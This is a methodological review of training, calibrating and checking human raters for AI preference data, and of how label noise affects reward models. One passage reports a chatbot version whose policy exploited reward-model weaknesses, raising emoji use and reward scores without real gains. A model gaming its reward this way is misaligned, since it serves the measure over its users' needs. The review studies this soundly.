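*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second dataset, does report agreement between raters, measured with quadratic weighted kappa. The researchers used about 1,000 raters and based their guidelines and screening on those of the first project. At least three raters scored each response.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
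|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

If these raters took a course like the first project's, they still reached only moderate agreement. Agreement on coherence looks worst partly because almost every response was coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when items are alike.

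Three things changed between the first two stages:

- The researchers and the vendor clarified the guidelines for edge cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account.
- When three raters' helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three raters who agreed most.
- At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor removed the work of raters whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

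Only the clarified guidelines could have taught the raters anything. For the last stage, the researchers also dropped about 10% of the samples, whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of all the annotations.

### Why keeping the closest three raters inflates agreement

Any five scores on a scale from 0 to 4 include three within two points of each other, because at least three must fall between 0 and 2 or at least three must be 3 or 4. Keeping only the three closest scores can therefore make raters appear to agree about anything.

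Suppose every rater picks a score at random, without reading the responses. Weighted kappa for the first three raters is 0. If the project adds two raters whenever the first three scores differ by more than two points, and keeps the three closest scores, kappa for the remaining scores is about 0.67.

This selection could explain most of the rise in agreement on helpfulness, although Nvidia's raters clearly weren't guessing. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of the responses, those with the widest disagreements, got two extra raters. When three scores span three points or more, the average squared difference between them is at least 4.7.

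The final helpfulness scores had a standard deviation of 1.27, so the average squared difference between ratings expected by chance is about 3.2. A kappa of 0.465 therefore implies an observed average of about 1.7. The fifth of responses with wide gaps would account for more than half of that. If selection reduced their average squared difference to 1, kappa for the whole dataset would rise to about 0.70, close to the reported 0.706, even if no rater judged any better.

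This estimate is rough because it assumes that the early scores had the same spread and the same share of wide gaps. The selection also didn't work perfectly, since some responses still had a gap of more than two points. This is possibly because the same people rated two responses to each prompt, and three raters who agree about one response may disagree about the other.

The figures for verbosity suggest that something besides this selection also helped. Verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness (a correlation of 0.06), and dropping samples with wide gaps in helpfulness raised agreement on verbosity by only 0.012, whereas the earlier changes had raised it by 0.194. Clearer guidelines may have caused that larger rise, but so may removing careless raters, who would have disagreed with others about everything. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have had the same raters score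 new responses before and after the clarification, and computed kappa with nobody removed.

### Written feedback in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected written feedback from more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries. Raters of science and programming answers needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. The paper gives instructions for the feedback but doesn't mention a training course.

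Each comment had to be 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, and start by stating whether the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. For code, the instructions encouraged raters to consider whether it followed good practice and had enough explanatory comments. Raters could check facts online but could not use language models. They read two responses to the same prompt and could revise both comments before submitting them, which the researchers say prevented overly harsh feedback on minor issues. Letting raters compare and revise in this way is an easy precaution against the severity that training produced in Kogan's trial.

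The fixed opening puts the verdict before the details, the reverse of the order in behavioural observation training. Some raters may therefore have looked for reasons to support a verdict they had already given.

The raters' comments averaged 438 characters, or roughly 70 words. Comments on code averaged 519 characters, which the researchers attribute to raters having concrete problems to point out. The researchers don't score the comments' quality with a measure like QuAL.

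The comments could be uneven. In a published example, three people reviewed a response about destination weddings, and only one gave an editor anything to change. That reviewer called the response mostly helpful but said the bullet point on "unique experiences" was generic and unnecessary. Another called it "mostly helpful" without naming a fault, and the third found it perfectly helpful.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the comments, but many of the model's comments described a response's quality without suggesting improvements. To get four useful comments, the researchers generated 16 and picked those with the most words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". The human comments may have had the same weakness, since the model learned from them, although imitation could also have made the weakness worse.

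One informal check on accuracy came from other raters, who edited the responses to fit the comments. Early on, many of these editors ignored the comments and made the changes they preferred. When the research team inspected the disagreements, it found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. The team attributed this to the editors having a reason to overlook serious faults, which took more work to fix. The comparison shows that the commenters did better than people with a motive to disagree, but it doesn't measure how often they were right.

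HelpSteer3 also used three to five raters per response and kept the three whose helpfulness ratings were closest. The researchers had found in early comments that outliers tended to be mistaken, for instance when one rater called a response slightly helpful and four called it perfect. This is probably true when the outlier has misread the prompt, but if four raters accept the one-hour drive to Canberra and the fifth looks it up, the rule would discard the only comment that mentions the error.

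Discarding a comment loses more than discarding one of several scores, because the comment may contain a fact that nobody else noticed. Selecting by the overall verdict can still preserve a range of criticisms, since three people who all find a response mostly helpful can name different faults.

### Hidden test items

Raters who did well in training can still rush once the work starts. In the 2019 OpenAI project, Scale AI checked for this by mixing items with known answers into the freelancers' ordinary work and keeping a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability.

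Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose such items, which they call golden questions. They argue that the right answer must be clear and that the item must look like all the others. To find candidates, they use an existing reward model. If it gives a probability p that the first answer is better, its certainty is

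$$c = 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is 0 for a toss-up and 1 for a sure choice. The project takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then check them. On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference on over 90% of its most certain pairs. That still leaves room for test items whose official answer is wrong.

In an experiment on Prolific, 90 people each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half the people, the tests were ordinary-looking golden questions. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to pick. Everyone knew that passing the tests earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

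| Type of test | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that golden questions identify good raters better. The gaps differ in that direction, but with 45 people per group each judging seven other pairs, chance would typically make them differ by five points or more. The other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a golden question predicts someone's judgement when the answer is less clear.

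Two tests are too few to distinguish careful raters from guessers. A careful rater who gets 90% of test items right passes both 81% of the time, and someone who guesses passes both 25% of the time. With 20 tests and a pass mark of 16, the careful rater passes about 96% of the time and the guesser less than 1%. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred items, partly because raters could otherwise learn to recognize the tests and guess on everything else.

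Golden questions are obvious by design, so they mainly measure attention. A rater could pass all of them and still miss a plausible but wrong driving time. A project would need less obvious items, such as answers with planted errors, to check whether raters learned the subtler parts of their training.

### Checking raters by expert or by repetition

A project can also have an expert check a sample of each person's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works badly when many pairs are close calls. In their model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

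$$P(\text{agree with expert}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

where c̄ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. If both would pick the more popular answer 75% of the time, c̄ is only 0.25.

The researchers propose showing raters some pairs twice instead. A careful rater gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2, so the chance of a repeated choice is

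$$P(\text{agree with self}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The table assumes that δ is 0.1.

| Check | Careful on every pair | Careful on 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert | 62.5% | 60% |
| Agreement with the rater's own earlier choice | 95% | 86% |

To tell these two raters apart with a 10% risk of error either way, the project would need to check about 2,500 pairs against the expert but only about 65 repeated pairs. Liu and colleagues estimate that expert checks would take fewer pairs, 100 to 500 per rater on three real datasets, but they assume a checker who knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. They add that a company with enough experts to check that many labels could have the experts do the labelling instead.

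Repeated pairs can cheaply detect random labels, but not systematic mistakes. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or who learned a bad rule in training, is perfectly consistent. A project still needs reference ratings to detect these mistakes.

### Paying raters who pass the checks

Either kind of check can decide who gets a bonus. The obvious scheme is a fixed bonus for anyone above a pass mark. More checks make the result more predictable, but raters can respond by cutting their effort until they are only just above the mark. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal one in which the company could see effort directly. With n checks, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to

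$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \ \text{ for a pass mark,} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for a bonus proportional to the score}$$

Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the first loss to about 42% of its size and the second to 25%. The golden questions paper points out that the pass mark has the advantage of giving the company clearer control over the minimum effort.

These are theoretical results about raters who weigh pay against effort. The Prolific experiment doesn't test them, because everyone in it could earn the bonus. Mitra and colleagues compared people with and without a bonus, and found that the bonus added little once workers had been screened or trained.

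### No randomized test of training

None of these projects seems to have assigned raters to training at random. Many developers disclose even less than these projects do. Wang and colleagues complain in the HelpSteer2 paper that Meta disclosed only that it had used over a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta reported only that it had used 10 million samples for preference modelling and another stage of training combined.

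A randomized test would add little to the cost of a large project. Suppose a project with 1,000 raters rewrites its guidelines and prepares a practice session. It could give both to a random half of the raters a month before the others, keep every label, and compare the two halves on 20 hidden items with planted errors. If raters averaged 80% on these items and their underlying skill varied by about 10 percentage points, the project would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.4 points.

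## Calibration rounds before rating model outputs

Some smaller projects do measure their raters before and after a lesson, though without a control group. They run a calibration round, in which raters score a trial batch on their own and then discuss it before the main work. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The project picks a small batch of outputs that covers the range raters will meet later.
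2. Each rater scores the batch without seeing anyone else's scores.
3. Someone compares the scores with one another and, if experts have scored the same batch, with theirs.
4. The raters discuss the largest disagreements. Where a criterion is ambiguous, they settle on one reading, and the project may rewrite its guidelines.
5. The raters score a second batch alone. If they agree well enough, the main work begins. Otherwise they go back to step 3.

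Suppose two raters give the five-stop Canberra answer a 4 and a 2 for coverage. In the meeting, they learn that one of them counted the stops, while the other looked for whether the trip was worth making. The group decides that coverage means answering the user's question, and someone adds this to the guidelines.

Higher agreement on the second batch may mean that the raters have learned a shared standard, but clearer wording, easier items or the removal of a rater could also explain it.

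### Seven raters and a workshop

The most detailed figures come from Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. They use "cognitive atrophy" to mean a pattern in which a chatbot used for mental-health support takes over coping and decision-making that users should practise themselves. They studied the chatbots' responses, not harm to users.

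Seven graduate students with clinical training coded 20 attributes. Five describe the user's message, such as whether it asks for a solution. Ten describe the response, such as how directive it is. The other five are yes-or-no flags for problems such as validating a harmful belief. Three experts wrote the coding scheme and agreed on the reference codes.

The raters studied a manual and practised before the first round, so their first scores don't show how untrained raters would perform. After that round they attended a workshop on their disagreements, then coded again. The table gives the percentage of each rater's codes that matched the experts', and kappa with the experts where the researchers report it.

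| Rater | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change in points | Kappa, user messages, round 2 | Kappa, responses, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 | Not given | Not given |

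Badawi and colleagues conclude that calibration was effective because all six raters they kept improved, by 4.6 points on average. But they had excluded a seventh rater partly for getting worse. With all seven included, the average gain is 3.8 points.

Each rater gave about 400 codes per round. Even if every code were independent, chance could move one rater's score up or down by about six points, so only the two gains of 7.8 points exceed that. Those two raters also started among the lowest three, and low scores tend to rise in the next round anyway.

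An appendix says the two rounds used different sets of items, although the main text could be read as saying that the raters coded the same items twice. The arithmetic supports the appendix, since one user message with responses from five models yields 5 + 15 × 5 = 80 codes, so 400 codes come from five messages, half of the ten in the exercise. The raters are therefore unlikely to have improved by remembering answers from the workshop. A difference in difficulty is a more likely explanation, because with only five messages per round, an easier second set would have raised everyone's score at once.

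### The change after chance correction

Badawi and colleagues report kappa only for the second round, where it averaged 0.67 for user messages and 0.66 for responses, so the published figures don't show whether agreement rose after correction for chance. Percentage agreement can rise without a rise in kappa. For example, if chance agreement was 50% in the first set and 59% in the second, the six raters' average kappa would be 0.48 both times.

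The matching rule also raises chance agreement. On six attributes, the researchers treated two neighbouring codes, such as partly accurate and fully accurate empathy, as the same. If raters used three codes equally often, merging two of them would raise chance agreement from 33% to 56%.

They don't report changes for individual attributes either. For the second round, they give average agreement with the experts for three groups: 87.3% on user messages, 77.9% on responses and 73.3% on the yes-or-no flags. They attribute the low figure for the flags to "yes" answers being rare, which would lower kappa but tend to raise percentage agreement. "Yes" answers weren't rare in their main results either. Raters gave them for 53% to 66% of the flags, depending on the model and the type of conversation. They don't report kappa for the flags, but if raters and experts each answered "yes" half the time,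 73.3% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.47.

The group figures also conflict with the overall ones. Averaging the group figures, weighted by the number of codes in each group, gives the first rater a second-round score of 78.2% instead of 82.8%, and the other five scores about a point lower than in the table. If the first-round scores stayed the same, raters 1 and 4 would have got worse between rounds, and the six raters' average gain would fall to 2.8 points. But the researchers may have used a slightly different matching rule for the group figures, which would have changed the first-round scores too.

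### Rewriting the guidelines between batches

A calibration round can change the guidelines as well as the raters. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) tracked agreement as both changed. Two raters with English teaching experience labelled learners' errors and wrote feedback on them in three batches of 114, 114 and 228 new errors. After each of the first two batches, they discussed their disagreements and updated the guidelines.

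| Exact agreement on | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | 63.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Which words to highlight | 18.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Whether a general rule explains the error | 70.2% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| Whether the feedback is a correction or a hint | 62.3% | 70.2% | 80.3% |

Agreement on the type of error rose even after correction for chance, with Krippendorff's alpha increasing from 0.601 to 0.794. The raters had 81 types to choose from, so chance matches were unlikely.

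After the first batch, Coyne and colleagues rewrote the guidelines on highlighting, and agreement on it rose by 33 points. It rose by only 2.5 points after the second batch. Highlighting is largely a matter of convention. If a learner writes "We put down the fire", one rater might mark only "down" and another "put down", and neither is wrong. The guidelines now ask for the whole verb. Raters can follow a rule like this as soon as they read it, but deciding what a learner has failed to understand takes judgement. This may be why agreement on the type of error rose more gradually.

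Part of the later improvement came from raters disagreeing less often about which errors to reject as unsuitable. When only one rater rejected an error, the researchers counted a disagreement on every measure. Working back from their figures suggests that such cases fell from about 11% of errors in the first two batches to about 7% in the third. That would add about four points to each row without any change in how the raters labelled the errors they both accepted.

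Both raters were co-authors, so they were learning the rules while writing them. To measure the effect of the written rules alone, the researchers could give the original and final versions to new raters who hadn't joined the discussions. The effect of HelpSteer2's clarified guidelines is also hard to isolate, since other changes accompanied them.

### Training without a second measurement

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) used a tutorial and a quiz instead of a group discussion. Their 64 raters judged feedback that language models had written on short stories. They found that raters needed training for this task, so everyone read detailed instructions with examples and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. After every batch, the researchers checked each rater's agreement with others and time per story, graded by hand the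 work of raters with unusual results, and replaced about 360 responses from people who failed the checks.

The paper gives no scores from before the tutorial, and the quiz and later checks also removed weak raters, so the tutorial's own effect can't be isolated. But final agreement varied widely by question. Alpha was 0.95 for whether the feedback suggested changes or called the story perfect, 0.61 for whether it was specific to the story, and 0.40 for whether following it would improve the story. When the feedback called a story perfect, alpha for whether the raters agreed with it was only 0.15. All the raters had taken the same tutorial, so a project can't assume that training that works for one criterion has worked for the rest.

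A meeting doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three contracted raters scored recorded conversations with a customer-support voice agent so the researchers could test whether an AI model's scores matched theirs. Each rater first scored five recordings alone, rating eight qualities from 1 to 5. The raters then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements one quality at a time and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. Nobody changed the rubric's wording, and the notes from the meeting were informal.

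The raters then went straight to the main batch of 209 recordings, without a second trial batch to test whether the meeting had worked. Alpha in the main batch ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight qualities, close to chance.

Sayyad and colleagues attribute these values to a ceiling effect, since alpha can be low when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5. This explanation is plausible for the ratings of how well the agent handled accents, where the average score was 4.88 and all three raters were within a point of one another on 88.5% of recordings.

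It doesn't explain the result for speech clarity. The researchers cite 90.9% agreement within one point, but that is the agreement between the AI model and the raters' average. The three raters' scores were within a point of one another on only 50.7% of recordings, and one rater averaged 3.74 while another averaged 4.85. For sound quality during interruptions, where the average of 3.20 was well below the ceiling, they were within a point on 17.7% of recordings. The raters evidently still had different standards, which the meeting was supposed to fix. They may have disagreed even more before it, but the researchers give no agreement figures for the first five recordings in their description of the calibration.

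### Scoring the criteria before choosing

A project can get some of the same benefit by changing the rating form. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to creative and other writing tasks into two groups. For one group, three raters ranked the two responses in each pair. For the other, they first scored five criteria (fit with the user's intent, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then gave an overall preference.

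Quan reports that raters agreed more on the overall preference when they had scored the criteria first. He puts the gain at 5 percentage points and the slowdown at only about 10%, because raters spend most of their time reading the responses. Raters also agreed more on the separate criteria than on a direct preference.

The gain is uncertain. If each group had 100 pairs and agreement was near 70%, the 95% confidence interval for a 5-point difference would run from about −4 to +14 points. But the form would plausibly help because, like performance dimension training, it draws attention to the separate criteria, and it does so on every pair, even if raters have forgotten their training.

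Filling in the form can't teach raters which answers deserve a 2 for logic, and it can lead them all to overlook a fault the form doesn't list. Quan's five criteria don't include factual accuracy. The five-stop plan for Canberra gives the wrong driving time but would score well on readability and richness, so raters who used this form might agree more often on choosing it.

Showing raters two outputs together can also make them more consistent. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared forms on which raters mark errors in translations. Raters agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they saw one at a time. They also marked errors more consistently across translations, by 38% for pairs of systems they saw side by side and by 19.5% for other pairs. A team that introduces a new form along with a calibration meeting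 could therefore mistake the form's effect for the meeting's.

### A fair test of calibration

To isolate the effect of training, a researcher should keep the form the same and vary the training and the guidelines separately. The researcher could rewrite the guidelines based on a pilot group's disagreements, freeze both the original and rewritten versions, and then randomly assign new raters to four groups, one for each combination of training condition and guideline version.

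| | Original guidelines | Rewritten guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Practise alone, no discussion | Starting point | Effect of the wording |
| Practise, then discuss with expert scores | Effect of training | Both together |

The raters who work alone should spend as long on the task as the others, since practice might help by itself. Everyone then scores new items. If half of each group scores batch X before the training and batch Y after it, and the other half does the reverse, any difference in difficulty between the batches cancels out. Repeating a few items would show how much better raters do when they can remember the answers.

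The test also needs reference ratings that don't come from the discussions. The stories that Rashkin and colleagues used would suit it well. They damaged about three-quarters of the stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or translating the story into German and back ten times. Raters wrote their own feedback before seeing the model's, so a researcher could check the raters' feedback against these planted errors.

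Agreement also needs to be measured carefully, because five people in one meeting can settle on a rule that nobody else would guess. If raters agree more with the people in their own meeting but no more with trained raters from other meetings, they have learned a rule specific to their group. Researchers should therefore hold several separate meetings and compare raters across them. They should also include every rater who starts the training in the analysis, even those who get worse.

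Such a trial could be fairly small. In Badawi and colleagues' first round, the seven raters' scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. With a similar spread, 16 trained and 16 untrained raters would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points. The same 32 raters could also test the guidelines, with eight in each of four groups, as long as training helps about equally under either version. The trial would need more raters if those in the same meeting tended to pick up the same mistakes.

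The last step is to test everyone on new items a month later. Three scorers using EFeCT, the scale for medical feedback, agreed far better just after a discussion than over their full sample. A benefit that fades within a month might still be enough for a project that collects all its labels in a week, but a longer project would have to repeat the training.

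## Whether more consistent labels make a better reward model

If a course or calibration round makes raters agree more, the reward model trained on their labels may improve, stay the same or get worse. The outcome depends on which errors the rater training removed, because random errors do little harm to a reward model, while errors that raters share do a lot.

### Random errors

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share e of the labels then flip at random because people misclick or lose concentration. The reward model sees A win with probability

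$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Let p be 0.9. If errors are independent, raters whose agreement rises from 70% to 80% cut their error rate from 18.4% to 11.3%. The last column below gives the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), which is the score gap a Bradley-Terry reward model would fit.

| Labels that flip | A wins | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 11.3% | 81% | 1.45 |
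| 18.4% | 75% | 1.11 |

At the higher error rate, the measured gap is half its true size, but A is still ahead. With enough labels, A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of them flip.

Random flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so engineers can't correct the scores by doubling them all, as they could if every gap were halved. Suppose 99% of careful raters reject an answer with a dangerous mistake, while 60% prefer a neat layout to a plain one. The true gaps are 4.60 and 0.41, so the mistake matters 11 times as much as the layout. With 18.4% of labels flipped, the gaps fall to 1.45 and 0.25, and the mistake matters less than six times as much. A policy trained on these scores would give up accuracy for neatness too readily. The effect is milder if raters seldom misjudge glaring mistakes, as seems likely.

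Researchers have tested this by corrupting labels on purpose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped up to 50% of the labels in a public dataset before training reward models. As more labels were swapped, the average gap between the models' scores for different answers shrank steadily, but one model was still over 61% accurate with 30% of the labels swapped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had already found that swapped labels lower a reward model's confidence more readily than its accuracy.

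Accuracy can stay almost the same while many of the model's preferences change, though. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but reversed the model's preference on 11% of pairs. If both figures describe the same pairs, about 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Models trained on pure noise ranked answers by length rather than at random.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much reducing label errors improves a reward model. The researchers replaced some labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

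| Random labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None added | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

A random label is wrong about half the time, so making 25% of the labels random flips roughly 12.5% of them. Interpolating between the table's rows gives an estimated accuracy gain of two to three points when the error rate falls from 18.4% to 11.3%. The estimate is uncertain because the labels also recorded how strong each preference was, and the original labels presumably contained errors. The benefit would probably be larger on difficult pairs, since the researchers found that noise reduced accuracy more on reasoning and hard chat questions than on safety.

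### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters choose an accurate answer over a longer one with a false claim 75% of the time. A trainer then teaches them to reward thoroughness, and they choose the longer answer 80% of the time. Agreement between two raters rises from 63% to 68%, but the accurate answer's reward score minus the longer answer's falls from +1.10 to −1.39. With more labels, the reward model would only learn the wrong ranking more reliably.

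Training can have this effect even if every rule is sensible, as when the physicians in Kogan's trial became too harsh as a group.

Any taste that raters share can cause the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. In versions 11 and 12, the share of responses with emojis rose sharply. A reward model scored version 12's responses higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a test with real users, one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly changed.

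The researchers changed the raters' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell in later versions. They blame version 12's failure on the policy exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so the raters may not have been at fault.

### Training against repeated labelling

Instead of training raters, a team can have several people label each pair and use the majority label. If three raters are each right 81.6% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 91.1% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a single trained rater.

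But the majority label costs three times as much, and the project could spend that money on labelling more pairs instead. As a rough rule, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² error-free labels when the reward model is learning something that affects each choice only slightly. A project that can pay for 300 labels therefore has these options.

| Use of 300 labels | Pairs labelled | Correct labels | Worth in error-free labels |
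|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters, three per pair | 100 | 91.1% | 68 |
| Untrained raters, one per pair | 300 | 81.6% | 120 |
| Trained raters, one per pair | 300 | 88.7% | 180 |

The majority labels are the most accurate but the least useful for training the reward model, because they cover a third as many pairs. Untrained raters would need to provide 450 single labels to match 300 from trained raters, so training the raters is worth up to the price of 150 labels for every 300 collected. Labeling the same pair more than once makes more sense when pairs are scarce or expensive to produce.

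In practice, raters' errors aren't fully independent. If all three raters believe the drive to Canberra takes one hour, the majority label will be wrong. Training can correct this mistake if the trainer knows about it, but repeated labeling can't.

Having several people label the same pair is more valuable for testing a reward model than for training one. *CharacterFlywheel* used three raters per pair. Training improved one type of reward model by about four percentage points when it was tested on pairs where all three raters agreed, but by at most 1.2 points when it was tested against one rater's label per pair. A team that tests its reward model on single labels could wrongly conclude that better labels made no difference.

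### Reward models trained on agreed and disputed pairs

If more consistent labels make a better reward model, a project might train only on the pairs that raters agree about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's summarization data. In that data, for example, raters split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and favored the same summary 22 to 0 in another.

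Researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that matched the range in the full dataset, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was the least accurate.

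They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means the model's scores put the summaries in the same order as the experts' ratings.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
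| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasize the mixture's strong results on coherence and relevance. But the mixture did much worse than the highest-agreement set on factual consistency, which measures whether the summary matches its source, and the two sets have the same average score. The random sample did best overall. Gooding and Mansoor say it closely resembled the mixture, so the gap between the two on factual consistency (0.69 versus 0.35) suggests that luck had a large effect on these results.

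In the last step, they used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The mixture gave the best results on ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. A higher ROUGE score is weak evidence of quality, since the three versions of ROUGE correlated with the experts' ratings of coherence at only 0.07 to 0.25.

Two later experiments also found little benefit from selecting pairs with high agreement. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated two-legged walker, then trained reward models on 100 pairs at a time. In the scores below, 1 means the walker did as well as one trained on the true reward.

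| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Random selection did best on two of the three tasks. A majority of 50 votes contains little random error unless the vote is nearly tied, so this experiment mostly shows which pairs are informative and provides little evidence about careless labelling.

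The other experiment, in *CharacterFlywheel*, compared training only on unanimous pairs with training on all pairs, using one randomly chosen label for each pair. On unanimous test pairs, the first method gave accuracies of 70.9% and 72.9% for two types of reward model, and the second gave 71.0% and 72.5%. The single labels did about as well and would have cost a third as much to collect. *CharacterFlywheel* cautions that the experiment measured how engaging a response is, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

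There is also evidence against keeping every disputed pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse. Reversing their labels improved the model, so many of those labels were probably wrong. But the model also learned superficial patterns from the pairs with the strongest preferences unless the researchers softened the labels.

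*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues for filtering out ambiguous pairs, based on a simulation. The researchers replaced the true preferences in some pairs with near coin flips, then tested on the original preferences. This shows that bad labels on clear pairs do harm, but not that honest labels on close pairs do.

These results are about choosing pairs, whereas rater training can raise agreement without changing the pairs. Raters usually agree when one answer is plainly better, so a project that keeps only agreed pairs ends up with easy ones and discards those that teach finer distinctions. The evidence therefore supports keeping pairs of varying difficulty, but it is no reason to leave raters untrained. A direct test would compare two chatbot reward models trained on the same pairs, one with labels from trained raters and the other with labels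 from untrained raters. The closest existing test is the delivery-van experiment, where the training that changed people's labels most did not clearly improve the learned rewards.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

On average, raters can't agree with one another more often than they repeat their own choices. This limit can be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", although with so few pairs the difference could be chance. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for testing models.

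Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

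Some of those differences were probably justified. Of 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs that the researchers examined, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater was scoring a different response, which may have been better or worse.

In PluriHarms, the researchers expected four of the seven pairs of prompts to get different scores. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. Raters reasonably scored the second prompt 23 points higher for harm on average. In the appendix's breakdown, about half of all differences above 15 points went in the direction the researchers expected.

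A stricter test leaves fewer inconsistent scores, but they are harder to justify. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the three PluriHarms pairs that made essentially the same request in different words, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

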